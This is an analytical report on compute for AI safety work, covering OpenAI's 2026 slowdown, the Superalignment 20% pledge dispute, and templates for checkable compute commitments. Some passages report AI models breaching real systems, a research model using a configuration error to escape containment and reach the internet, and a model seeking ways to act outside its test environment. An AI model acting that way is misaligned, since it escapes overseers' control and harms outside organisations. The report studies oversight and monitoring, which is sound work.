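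On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the breach. Under the framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

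OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many other workloads (individual training or testing jobs) could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads first.

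OpenAI had also extended its automated monitoring from the work it considered riskiest to a much wider range of training and testing. Staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimated the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

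The 20% is a share of the compute used for monitored inference, not of all OpenAI's compute. If monitored inference took up 30% of a company's compute, monitoring it would require another 6%. The figure is also separate from the fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised in 2023. The overhead is used to check other teams' models and gives alignment researchers no chips for their own experiments. Those researchers gained more directly from being first to move to the new environments, since early access can be worth as much as extra chips while other work is stopped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also increasing the compute for understanding how its systems reason and act, but gives no amount.

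The slowdown did not stop releases. Liu reported that Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement.

Later that month OpenAI disclosed another escape, in which a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company again paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* dates the escape to 20 September, while KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on frontier models on 1 October, without internet access.

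It is unclear what happened to the large run that OpenAI put on hold in August. The October reports describe frontier training in general and do not mention that run. In November OpenAI said METR would examine its largest reinforcement-learning run to date. This could be the same run, a redesigned version of it, or a different one.

### Three explanations for the slowdown

OpenAI's slowdown could be an example of a policy window: the July breach could have made executives willing to accept trade-offs they had previously avoided. The slowdown could also have followed from the company's written framework or from beliefs its leaders already held.

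The dates support the first explanation for at least part of the slowdown. OpenAI restricted its models' ability to run code and use the internet immediately after the breach, more than two weeks before it announced the Astra finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said earlier in the week of that announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). But OpenAI also said in its announcement that day that the incident and the Astra finding had added urgency to the work, and a company has an interest in appearing to follow a plan.

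OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* best explains the company's treatment of Astra. It requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause development while OpenAI worked out further protections. After the finding, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. But the rule for Critical models can't explain why OpenAI also required monitoring of reinforcement learning and tool-based tests for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had rated one level below Critical.

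OpenAI's leaders may have needed little persuading. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, signed the July petition for the industry to pace AI development. In a September essay quoted in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer". Holding the largest run until there was more evidence of alignment fits this view better than it fits a rule about cyberattacks. However, the petition came after the breach and the essay after the pause, so neither shows what Pachocki believed in June. OpenAI's leaders had also warned about dangerous AI for years, yet Forlini reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Even if belief played a part, something else must have prompted the pause in the summer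 of 2026.

| Measure | When OpenAI introduced or disclosed it | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on code and internet use in research | Just after the breach | The incident |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | After the 7 August finding | The framework |
| Wider monitoring of Sol-level models | Disclosed by 18 August | The incident or leaders' beliefs |
| Largest run on hold | Disclosed by 18 August | Leaders' beliefs, perhaps strengthened by the incident |

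The explanations probably apply together. Dated internal documents could show how much each contributed. If safety staff proposed the wider monitoring in the spring and executives refused to pay for it, its approval in August would be strong evidence that the breach opened a window of opportunity. If executives had already approved the compute in June, the breach would have affected only the timetable. The minutes of the meetings on Astra might show whether anyone considered carrying on despite the framework. Training records could show whether OpenAI was covering up a disappointing run, as some commenters suspected.

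Future cases could also help separate the effect of the framework from the effect of an incident. One useful case would be a model that reaches the Critical level when there has been no recent scandal. Another would be a serious breach by a weaker model.

Anthropic offers an imperfect comparison. It also found in July that its models had breached real systems during tests, but according to Constantin, it said it did not need to slow down. In February it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead. Axios reports that in June the company called for a global pause, which is compatible with its February position because that argument was only against pausing alone.

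The comparison suggests that an incident alone does not lead to a pause, and that a written commitment may make one more likely. But Anthropic may have judged its incidents less serious or its existing controls stronger, and two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Nothing public shows that a safety team at OpenAI had a proposal waiting when the breach occurred. The company announced its new monitoring system four weeks after disclosing the breach, which would have been quick for a system designed from scratch. But it already monitored its riskiest work, so it had something to extend. That is consistent with Kingdon's advice to prepare, but it isn't evidence that any team's preparation persuaded the executives.

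### What waiting for an incident costs

A safety team should prepare for an incident but can't responsibly wait for one. An incident may harm outsiders, as it did Hugging Face. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in compute, not including the cost of delayed research.

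A team that holds back a warning until executives seem more receptive shares responsibility for what happens in the meantime. In July, OpenAI described a new model that, on reaching the limits of its test environment, often kept trying where earlier models would have stopped, including by looking for ways to act outside that environment. A safety team that observes such behavior has reason to ask for better containment at once, even if executives are busy with a launch.

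Remedies adopted after an incident may also be rushed. OpenAI first stopped broad classes of work and then had to decide, one workload at a time, what could safely restart. An emergency stop can halt alignment experiments along with everything else, which is presumably why OpenAI later moved them first. The September escape came after the company had strengthened its controls. Haste may not have caused it, since any complicated set of controls can contain errors. But before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Such a test is easier to do thoroughly when no large run is on hold until it finishes.

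Attention also fades. Kingdon observed that windows close when people feel they have dealt with the problem, when the event that opened them passes from view, or when the people in charge change. The OpenAI case can't show how quickly this happens at a developer, because the September escape renewed the executives' concern before it had time to fade. But demand for chips stayed high. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the company's prices for outside developers. A safety team that has the executives' attention should therefore ask first for what will be hardest to get in a calm quarter, such as a recurring compute budget or a required test, and leave one-off experiments for the next budget round.

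## Reported disputes over compute promised for alignment work

A safety team can persuade executives and still not get the compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case. The company publicly promised a large amount of compute for the team's field of research, and ten months later one of the team's two leaders resigned, complaining of a compute shortage. People still disagree about what OpenAI promised, how much the team received and whether the company broke its word.

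### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in a post by its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. They gave themselves four years to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, a model roughly as good at the research as a person, and run it on "vast amounts of compute". To trust such a model, the team needed ways to train it on tasks that people can't judge well and to search it for hidden faults. The team also planned to deliberately train some models to be misaligned to check whether its tests caught them.

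OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the compute pledge. In the opening lines, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and giving "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised to devote the same 20%, spread over four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" for that problem but expected many other teams to contribute.

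In the first version, the compute seems to go to the team, while in the second it goes to a research problem. Both versions cover a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it would own later. That limit was easy to miss. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14*, a newsletter from that month, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

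Leike and Sutskever wrote the post, so they presumably had some say in its wording. It isn't publicly known whether they asked for a clearer schedule and failed to get one.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn's half-dozen sources agree that the team's regular budget never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that executives routinely refused its requests for compute beyond that budget. According to the sources, Murati helped make these decisions and McGrew conveyed them. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

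These accounts do not show that the team could have used a fifth of OpenAI's compute. It had about 25 members at the end, and an executive with many other requests might reasonably have doubted that they were ready for so much. That would be a good reason to start the team on a smaller allocation, but a weaker one for routinely refusing it extra chips when it was already far below the promised amount.

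Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months, sometimes struggling for compute and finding its research harder and harder to do. Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote his closing appeal to OpenAI's employees to change the culture. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. OpenAI told the remaining members that it was reassigning them.

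Leike's statement is valuable because he put his name to it and had led the team throughout. However, his remarks about compute do not mention the 20% or any other figure. The claim that OpenAI failed to deliver a specific amount comes from the anonymous sources.

Kahn's anonymous sources said they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (company shares they had already earned) or both. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees who criticised the company risked losing their vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing the paperwork. People who speak despite the risk of losing equity probably believe what they are saying, but they may also resent how the company treated the team. Readers can't tell which sources had seen the budgets and which had only heard about them.

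### Whether the trouble predated the board crisis

The sources disagree about when the compute shortage began. Five said access worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman with Sutskever's vote and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

These accounts differ mainly on how much the crisis mattered. Their timelines conflict less than they seem to, since a shortage can begin in July and get worse in December. Leike wrote in May of "the past few months", which suggests that conditions had deteriorated but doesn't rule out earlier trouble.

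This is hard to settle because the team had existed for only about 19 weeks when the board acted, long enough for one or two quarterly budgets. It was still recruiting, and a team still planning its experiments may not notice a small budget. The quarterly allocations would be better evidence than anyone's memory. If the team's share was as low in the autumn of 2023 as in the spring of 2024, the lone source was right about the cause, even if most members only noticed the shortage later.

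The five sources' account depends largely on Sutskever's role as the team's sponsor. Some reports said he continued to lead it remotely after the crisis, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving and played no part in directing it. The team then had to seek chips from company leaders, including the chief executive whom Sutskever, its co-leader, had tried to remove, and it had nobody else with comparable influence.

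Kahn's sources describe the team losing Sutskever as an advocate rather than facing retaliation. The team might have lost ground even if he had stayed, because Altman returned with the staff's support and competing demands for chips may have grown over the winter.

Sutskever's standing with Altman may also have been falling before the vote. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the magazine's April 2026 investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on memos alleging deception by Altman. According to the article, Sutskever helped compile the memos and OpenAI board members saw them. If relations between the two men had already soured, Sutskever, the team's sponsor, was losing influence over budgets some time before he lost his position, which would help reconcile the five sources with the sixth.

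### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Greg Brockman replied on X, thanking Leike and writing that OpenAI's safety work had to keep rising to "match the stakes of each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and close attention at every step. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. None of the passages Kahn quotes deals with Leike's complaint about compute.

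The change of emphasis still matters for the pledge. OpenAI has an obvious reason to give chips to tests of a model it is about to release, because the release depends on them, whereas Superalignment was studying systems that did not exist yet. If OpenAI counts both as safety work, it can increase its total spending on safety while giving less to the research it described in July 2023.

In a letter on 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (US Senate, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage would be.

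Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to NDTV, the company said it would continue to uphold the promise. The letter also said that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated on X the next day that it covered "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI did not give a percentage, and the senators' question did not require one because the company had answered yes.

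The wording of the pledge had changed several times by then, and the senators were responsible for some of the changes.

| Statement | Which compute | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, opening lines | Secured by July 2023 | "This effort", apparently the new team | Not given, though the team's goal was four years away |
| OpenAI's announcement, later paragraph | Secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams | Four years |
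| Senators' question | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not given |
| OpenAI's letter to the senators | What it "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Altman's post | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not given |

OpenAI has a fair point that the pledge was not for one team, since it wrote in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement contradicts its claim that the pledge covered safety in general. In it, OpenAI described the new work as an addition to its existing work to make current models safer and reduce risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. If the 20% had included that existing work, OpenAI could have met part of the pledge without doing anything new.

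The best-supported reading, which lies between the two positions, is that OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did the work. On this reading, a low budget for the Superalignment team does not prove that OpenAI fell short, because other teams might have used the rest. It seems unlikely that they used much, since AIwire reports that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the Superalignment team, and OpenAI has not identified another group doing this research on a comparable scale.

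Another objection applies regardless of who was supposed to get the chips. The team was OpenAI's main bet on the problem, so its leaders needed to know when to expect more compute, and one of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told them. Without a schedule, a four-year promise can be useless for planning research even if the company technically keeps it.

No testimony about the 20% pledge appears to have come to light from *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. Sutskever testified in May 2026, and *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026) reports that he described the Superalignment team's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term". The judge had discouraged discussion of the wider subject of AI safety, telling lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence"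 (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*), but the verdict does not settle whether the company kept the pledge.

### What 20% could mean

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

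Suppose OpenAI's capacity was 100 units a year in July 2023 and that it triples every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units. The table compares the three readings with the popular belief that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute. Each cell gives the units due that year and, in brackets, their share of that year's capacity.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units | Share of four-year capacity |
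|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute (popular belief) | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 | 0.5% |
| Back-loaded | 1 (1%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 15 (0.6%) | 20 | 0.5% |

The popular belief and the most generous of the three readings require the same amount of compute in the first year, which may be why so few people noticed the difference. By the fourth year, the popular belief requires 27 times as much as that reading. Over the whole period, it requires 40 times as much as either of the two smallest readings.

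Tripling is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is about spending rather than capacity. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Capacity can grow faster than spending when newer chips do more work per dollar, or more slowly when prices rise.

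The result also depends on how one measures capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses chip sales to estimate that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

If capacity only doubled each year, 20 units would be 2.5% of the total in the fourth year, and if it quadrupled, they would be 0.3%. At any of these growth rates, a fixed amount of promised compute loses most of its share of the total within four years, and the people who receive it compete with teams whose budgets may be growing with the company.

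### How the reported 1 to 2% compares

*Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short summary of the New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2% of compute. This figure is second-hand, and the summary does not state who estimated it, which months it covers or what total it is a share of, so it should carry little weight on its own. It is consistent with Kahn's sources, who said the team received far less than 20%.

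If the figure is right, the amount of compute it implies depends on the missing total. It would mean 1 to 2 units a year if the total was OpenAI's capacity in July 2023. The total might instead be the company's capacity as it grew. If capacity tripled smoothly during the first year, it would have averaged about 168 units a year over the ten and a half months before the team was dissolved, and 1 to 2% of that is about 1.7 to 3.4 units a year. The next table shows how much of the compute due at that stage the team would have received, assuming that the whole pledge was for the team.

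| Reading | Units due in year 1 | Received, if 1–2% of July 2023 capacity | Received, if 1–2% of growing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 5–10% | 8–17% |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 20–40% | 34–67% |
| Back-loaded | 1 | 100–200% | 170–340% |

Even on the most generous reading, growth in OpenAI's capacity does not explain the low percentage. Capacity would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months to May 2024 for 20 units to shrink to 2% of the total. In the third year, however, 1 to 2% of 900 units would be 9 to 18 units, not far short of 20.

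On the back-loaded reading, the team was on schedule or ahead of it, and nobody can yet say that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027. The original plan partly supports this reading, since it needed "vast amounts of compute" only once the automated researcher existed. Later models are also better subjects for research on superhuman AI than the models of 2023.

But the team had to build the automated researcher first, and that required experiments too. The last instalment would also be only 0.6% of OpenAI's capacity by the time it arrived, which is hard to describe as vast. Gan's economic model gives another reason to doubt that waiting is wise. Under its baseline conditions, a lab that diverts compute from customers to safety should front-load safety compute relative to customer use. Gan also tested rules that fix a constant share before anyone knows how productive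 safety research will be. Committing early had little downside unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. The model describes a hypothetical lab, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI meant, but it doesn't support holding compute back until the fourth year.

The pledge is very easy to keep if it is read as back-loaded and if, as OpenAI claims, it covers all safety work. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 uses about a fifth as much compute as the inference it checks. In the fourth year of the example, monitoring 75 units of inference (less than 3% of the company's capacity) would use all 15 units due. OpenAI could then fulfill the pledge without giving alignment researchers any chips for their own experiments. Leike seems very unlikely to have had such a promise in mind when he said that 20% was not a small amount.

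The accusation that OpenAI never delivered is well supported if the pledge meant 20 units a year for superintelligence alignment, as the team's leaders and most outsiders seem to have understood it. The accusation is weaker if the pledge meant 5 units a year, and premature if it meant that most of the compute would come in later years. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing its schedule and the amounts it has spent so far.

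### Safety shares at other developers

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development done by AI itself took about 12%. OpenAI has not disclosed an equivalent figure for safety work.

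The 6% covers a single week, which could be unrepresentative if it included a large training run or a burst of testing before a release. It is also a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. If research took 68% of Anthropic's compute, as in Dean and Larsen's illustrative split, safety work would have taken about 4% of the total. Anthropic also has its own definition of safety work, which may not match Dean and Larsen's or OpenAI's. The 6% therefore can't show that Anthropic treats its safety researchers better than OpenAI treated the Superalignment team.

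A small share of a large company's compute can still be a lot. You's figure for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill between July and September 2026 is nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If half of the $10 billion went to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million of compute in three months. A safety lead negotiating for chips therefore needs to track both the amount and the share, since the amount can rise every year while the share falls.

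Anthropic made the estimate itself, but it plans to let outsiders check such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements for tracking AI development. The company says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It also expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. No dispute over compute for Anthropic's safety teams is publicly known.

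Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have not, as far as is known, disclosed what share of their compute goes to safety work. No disputes over safety compute at these companies in 2025 or 2026 have come to light either. The known conflicts over chips at Google and SpaceX involved other work.

Even if a safety team's chip count leaked, its share of the company's compute would be hard to work out at some of these companies. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI products. A safety team with 50,000 of those chips would have 5% of DeepMind's compute at the low end and 2% at the high end. Meta's total is uncertain for the same reason.

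The absence of reports is weak evidence that safety teams at these companies get what they need. The dispute at OpenAI became public because a team leader resigned and openly criticised the company, and because others talked to a reporter despite fearing they would lose their equity. OpenAI had also published a percentage that reporters and senators could ask about. If a developer has never named a figure, it can refuse the same requests for compute and outsiders can't accuse it of breaking a promise.

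## Writing a compute commitment that can be checked

OpenAI's 2023 pledge named a percentage but left the schedule and the recipient unclear, so people still disagree about whether the company kept it. A safety team can avoid this kind of dispute by writing down the terms as soon as executives agree to them. The terms are clear enough if two people who want different answers, such as the team's leader and the chief financial officer, would agree from the company's records on whether the commitment was kept.

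### Terms to write down

| Term | What to decide | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Whether a share refers to chips owned, chips used, research compute or spending | The two sides calculate different percentages from the same chips |
| Period and schedule | Start and end dates, and the amount due each quarter | The company postpones most of the compute |
| Chip type and quality | Which chips, how many are connected, and whether other jobs can interrupt them | The team gets chips that cannot run its experiments |
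| Work that counts | A project list or definition, including the treatment of monitoring | The company counts work it was already doing |
| Refusals | Who may refuse or withdraw compute, on what grounds and how quickly | Requests lapse without a decision |
| Unused time | Whether the team keeps, lends or loses it | The team runs pointless jobs to protect its budget |
| Reporting | Who counts the hours delivered, and who sees the count | Each side trusts only its own figures |

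A commitment to a share of compute needs a clearly defined total because developers don't own all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each developer uses, which differs from what it owns because some developers rely mainly on rented chips. If a company owns 100,000 chips and rents 400,000, a safety team with 2,000 has 2% of the chips the company owns but 0.4% of those it uses.

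A chip count also leaves out how fast the chips are and how they are connected. If the newest chip does three times the work of the one it replaces, 2,000 old chips do the work of about 670 new ones. The company can correct for this by counting in H100-equivalents, but it must also say how the chips are connected. Two thousand chips in one fast network can train a fairly large model, while the same number split into separate groups of eight are mostly suited to small experiments.

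No executive will promise never to take chips back, so the team should ask for narrow grounds and a written reason for each refusal. The reasons then form a record that the team can show to its sponsor or the board. The wording could be short:

> From 1 April to 30 June, the alignment team will have 2,000 H100-equivalent chips, in connected groups of at least 256, for the projects on the attached list. Only the chief executive may withdraw them, in writing, and only for a security emergency or a legal order. The company will replace the lost hours next quarter. The team may lend chips it does not need and recall them with 48 hours' notice. Every two weeks, the finance department will tell the team and the board's safety committee how many chip-hours the team received.

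### How large the request looks

April to June has 91 days, so 2,000 chips running day and night would provide 2,000 × 91 × 24 = 4,368,000 chip-hours, or about 4.37 million. The table uses an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and an assumed fleet of 500,000 similar chips.

| Way of stating the request | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 |
| Chip-hours in the quarter | 4.37 million |
| Cost of the quarter | $8.7 million |
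| Cost of a year, if renewed each quarter | $35 million |
| Share of the whole fleet | 0.4% |
| Share of non-capabilities research, if that uses 4% of the fleet | 10% |

All of these figures describe the same chips. The safety team will want to quote the 0.4%, while a product head who needs the chips may prefer to cite the $35 million a year. An executive who thinks the company already does plenty of safety research can point out that one team is asking for a tenth of the compute for all such work. A team that presents only the smallest figure will look evasive when someone works out the largest, so it should give the chip count, the cost and the share together.

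The cost depends on the price assigned to each chip-hour, which is partly a choice. At $4 per chip-hour, the quarter would cost $17.5 million. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the company pays little more than the electricity, but if it has to turn customers away, it loses what they would have paid.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third of this went to serving customers. The invented request would come to about 0.2% of the average quarterly bill. Companies face legal consequences for misleading investors in IPO filings, so outsiders may find a share of spending easier to trust than a share of chips.

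The choice also matters after the company agrees. If the fleet doubles to a million chips within a year, a promise of 2,000 chips falls to 0.2% of the total, while a promise of 0.4% grows to 4,000 chips. If the fleet instead shrinks because the company shuts down old data centres, a promise of 0.4% gives the team fewer than 2,000 chips. A team can protect itself in both cases by asking for 2,000 chips or 0.4% of the fleet, whichever is greater.

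Delivery is easiest to check in chip-hours. Machines fail and jobs wait for data, so the team may be able to use its assigned chips only 80% of the time, which would give it 3.49 million usable chip-hours. The company should specify in the commitment whether it is promising assigned or usable hours.

### Disclosures that outsiders can verify

A safety team may accept the finance department's count, but outsiders have no reason to trust it. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed that developers publish "verified compute allocation disclosures". The proposal is mainly meant to slow capability research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. A safety team could use the same records to check whether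 it had received the compute it was promised.

Dean and Larsen describe four steps. In the first, the company logs every job in a database that accounts for all its compute. Each entry records the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and who ran the job. For research jobs, the log also records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. Entries for monitoring identify the work being monitored, so a reader could separate monitoring overhead from safety research.

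The company then converts compute from different chips into a common unit, uses AI and people to sort jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and estimates how much compute was idle. This produces a split like Dean and Larsen's illustrative one, which includes 64% for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers.

The company would then publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, compared with about 45% if only 2% were mislabelled. A reader would still have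 to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

Dean and Larsen want the disclosure made in a form that carries penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect that the threat of liability would make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves.

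Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says the auditor must establish both that the company is using the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that it has no compute the auditor can't see. A company could pass an inspection of its own data centres while running forbidden experiments on chips rented elsewhere.

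The proposal is better suited to capping capability research than to checking a small safety budget. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not be reliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the 4% allotted to all non-capabilities research in the example. A safety team therefore needs its own line in the records that lists its projects and counts their hours.

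A cap also would not automatically give safety researchers the compute it freed. In Dean and Larsen's second example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Customers gain 32 percentage points, while non-capabilities research and safeguard classifiers gain seven points each.

Checking a promise within one company is much easier than verifying a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the technical tools for verifying an international agreement are not ready to deploy. But a safety team and a finance department can already read the same logs. If they also want an outside auditor, they could borrow from the protocols in OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments, which cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

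### Work that serves both safety and capability

Much alignment research also makes models more useful, and Dean and Larsen's rule counts all such joint work as capabilities work.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain that the rule is this strict because they want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on and that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid a limit. They would therefore rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The simplest definition would count everything a developer does, but they exclude "narrow safety activities", partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They would drop this exclusion if it proved too hard to judge.

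The same strictness is useful in a promise to a safety team because it stops the company from counting research that product managers would have funded anyway. But it could also push the team away from useful work. If a better training method would fix a dangerous fault and also raise the model's test scores, a team whose budget excludes work with both benefits has a reason to leave the fault to someone else.

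One solution is to report joint work separately. Suppose the team uses 1,400 of its 2,000 chips on tests and research with no obvious commercial use, and 600 on a training method that also improves the product. The company could promise at least 1,200 chips for safety-only work and let the team divide the rest as it likes. Nobody then has to decide whether the training method is "really" safety research. Someone still has to decide which work counts as safety-only, ideally a person who doesn't control either team's budget, and that decision should come before the work starts.

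Monitoring needs its own line too, because its overhead grows with customer traffic and could otherwise use up the alignment team's 2,000 chips in a busy quarter.

### Budgets, queue priority and blocking rules

A clear commitment lets people see when the company breaks it, but the safety team still has to persuade executives to make and renew it. Companies can reduce the team's dependence on persuading executives in three ways.

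| Arrangement | What the team gains | How executives can weaken it | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced budget | Chips that managers may not divert | Shrink it at the next budget round | Long research projects |
| Priority in the chip queue | Quick access when a result needs follow-up | Lower the priority or add exceptions | Short, urgent tests |
| Blocking rule | A training run or release that waits for safety work | Accept the remaining risk or narrow the rule | Tests and safeguards for a particular model |

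A ring-fenced compute budget is one that managers may not divert to other work. Researchers can plan around it, which would have helped a team like Superalignment, whose experiments reportedly depended on repeated requests for compute. But the protection usually ends with the budget period, so a two-year budget with a guaranteed minimum is more valuable than a larger one that executives can cancel after three months.

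Queue priority works through the software that assigns jobs to chips. Jobs normally wait until enough chips are free. A high-priority job goes to the front and may interrupt others, which then lose any work since their last save. Suppose the team could claim 2,000 chips at top priority for 14 days instead of holding them all quarter. That would be 672,000 chip-hours, or about $1.3 million, which is 15% of the original request.

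This may be the easiest of the three arrangements to win, because other teams can use the chips for most of the quarter. It also deals with the surprising result in the third week that no one had budgeted for. Checking it would require the company to report how long the team's jobs waited and how often someone overrode their priority, because a total of chip-hours would not show that every job had started a month late.

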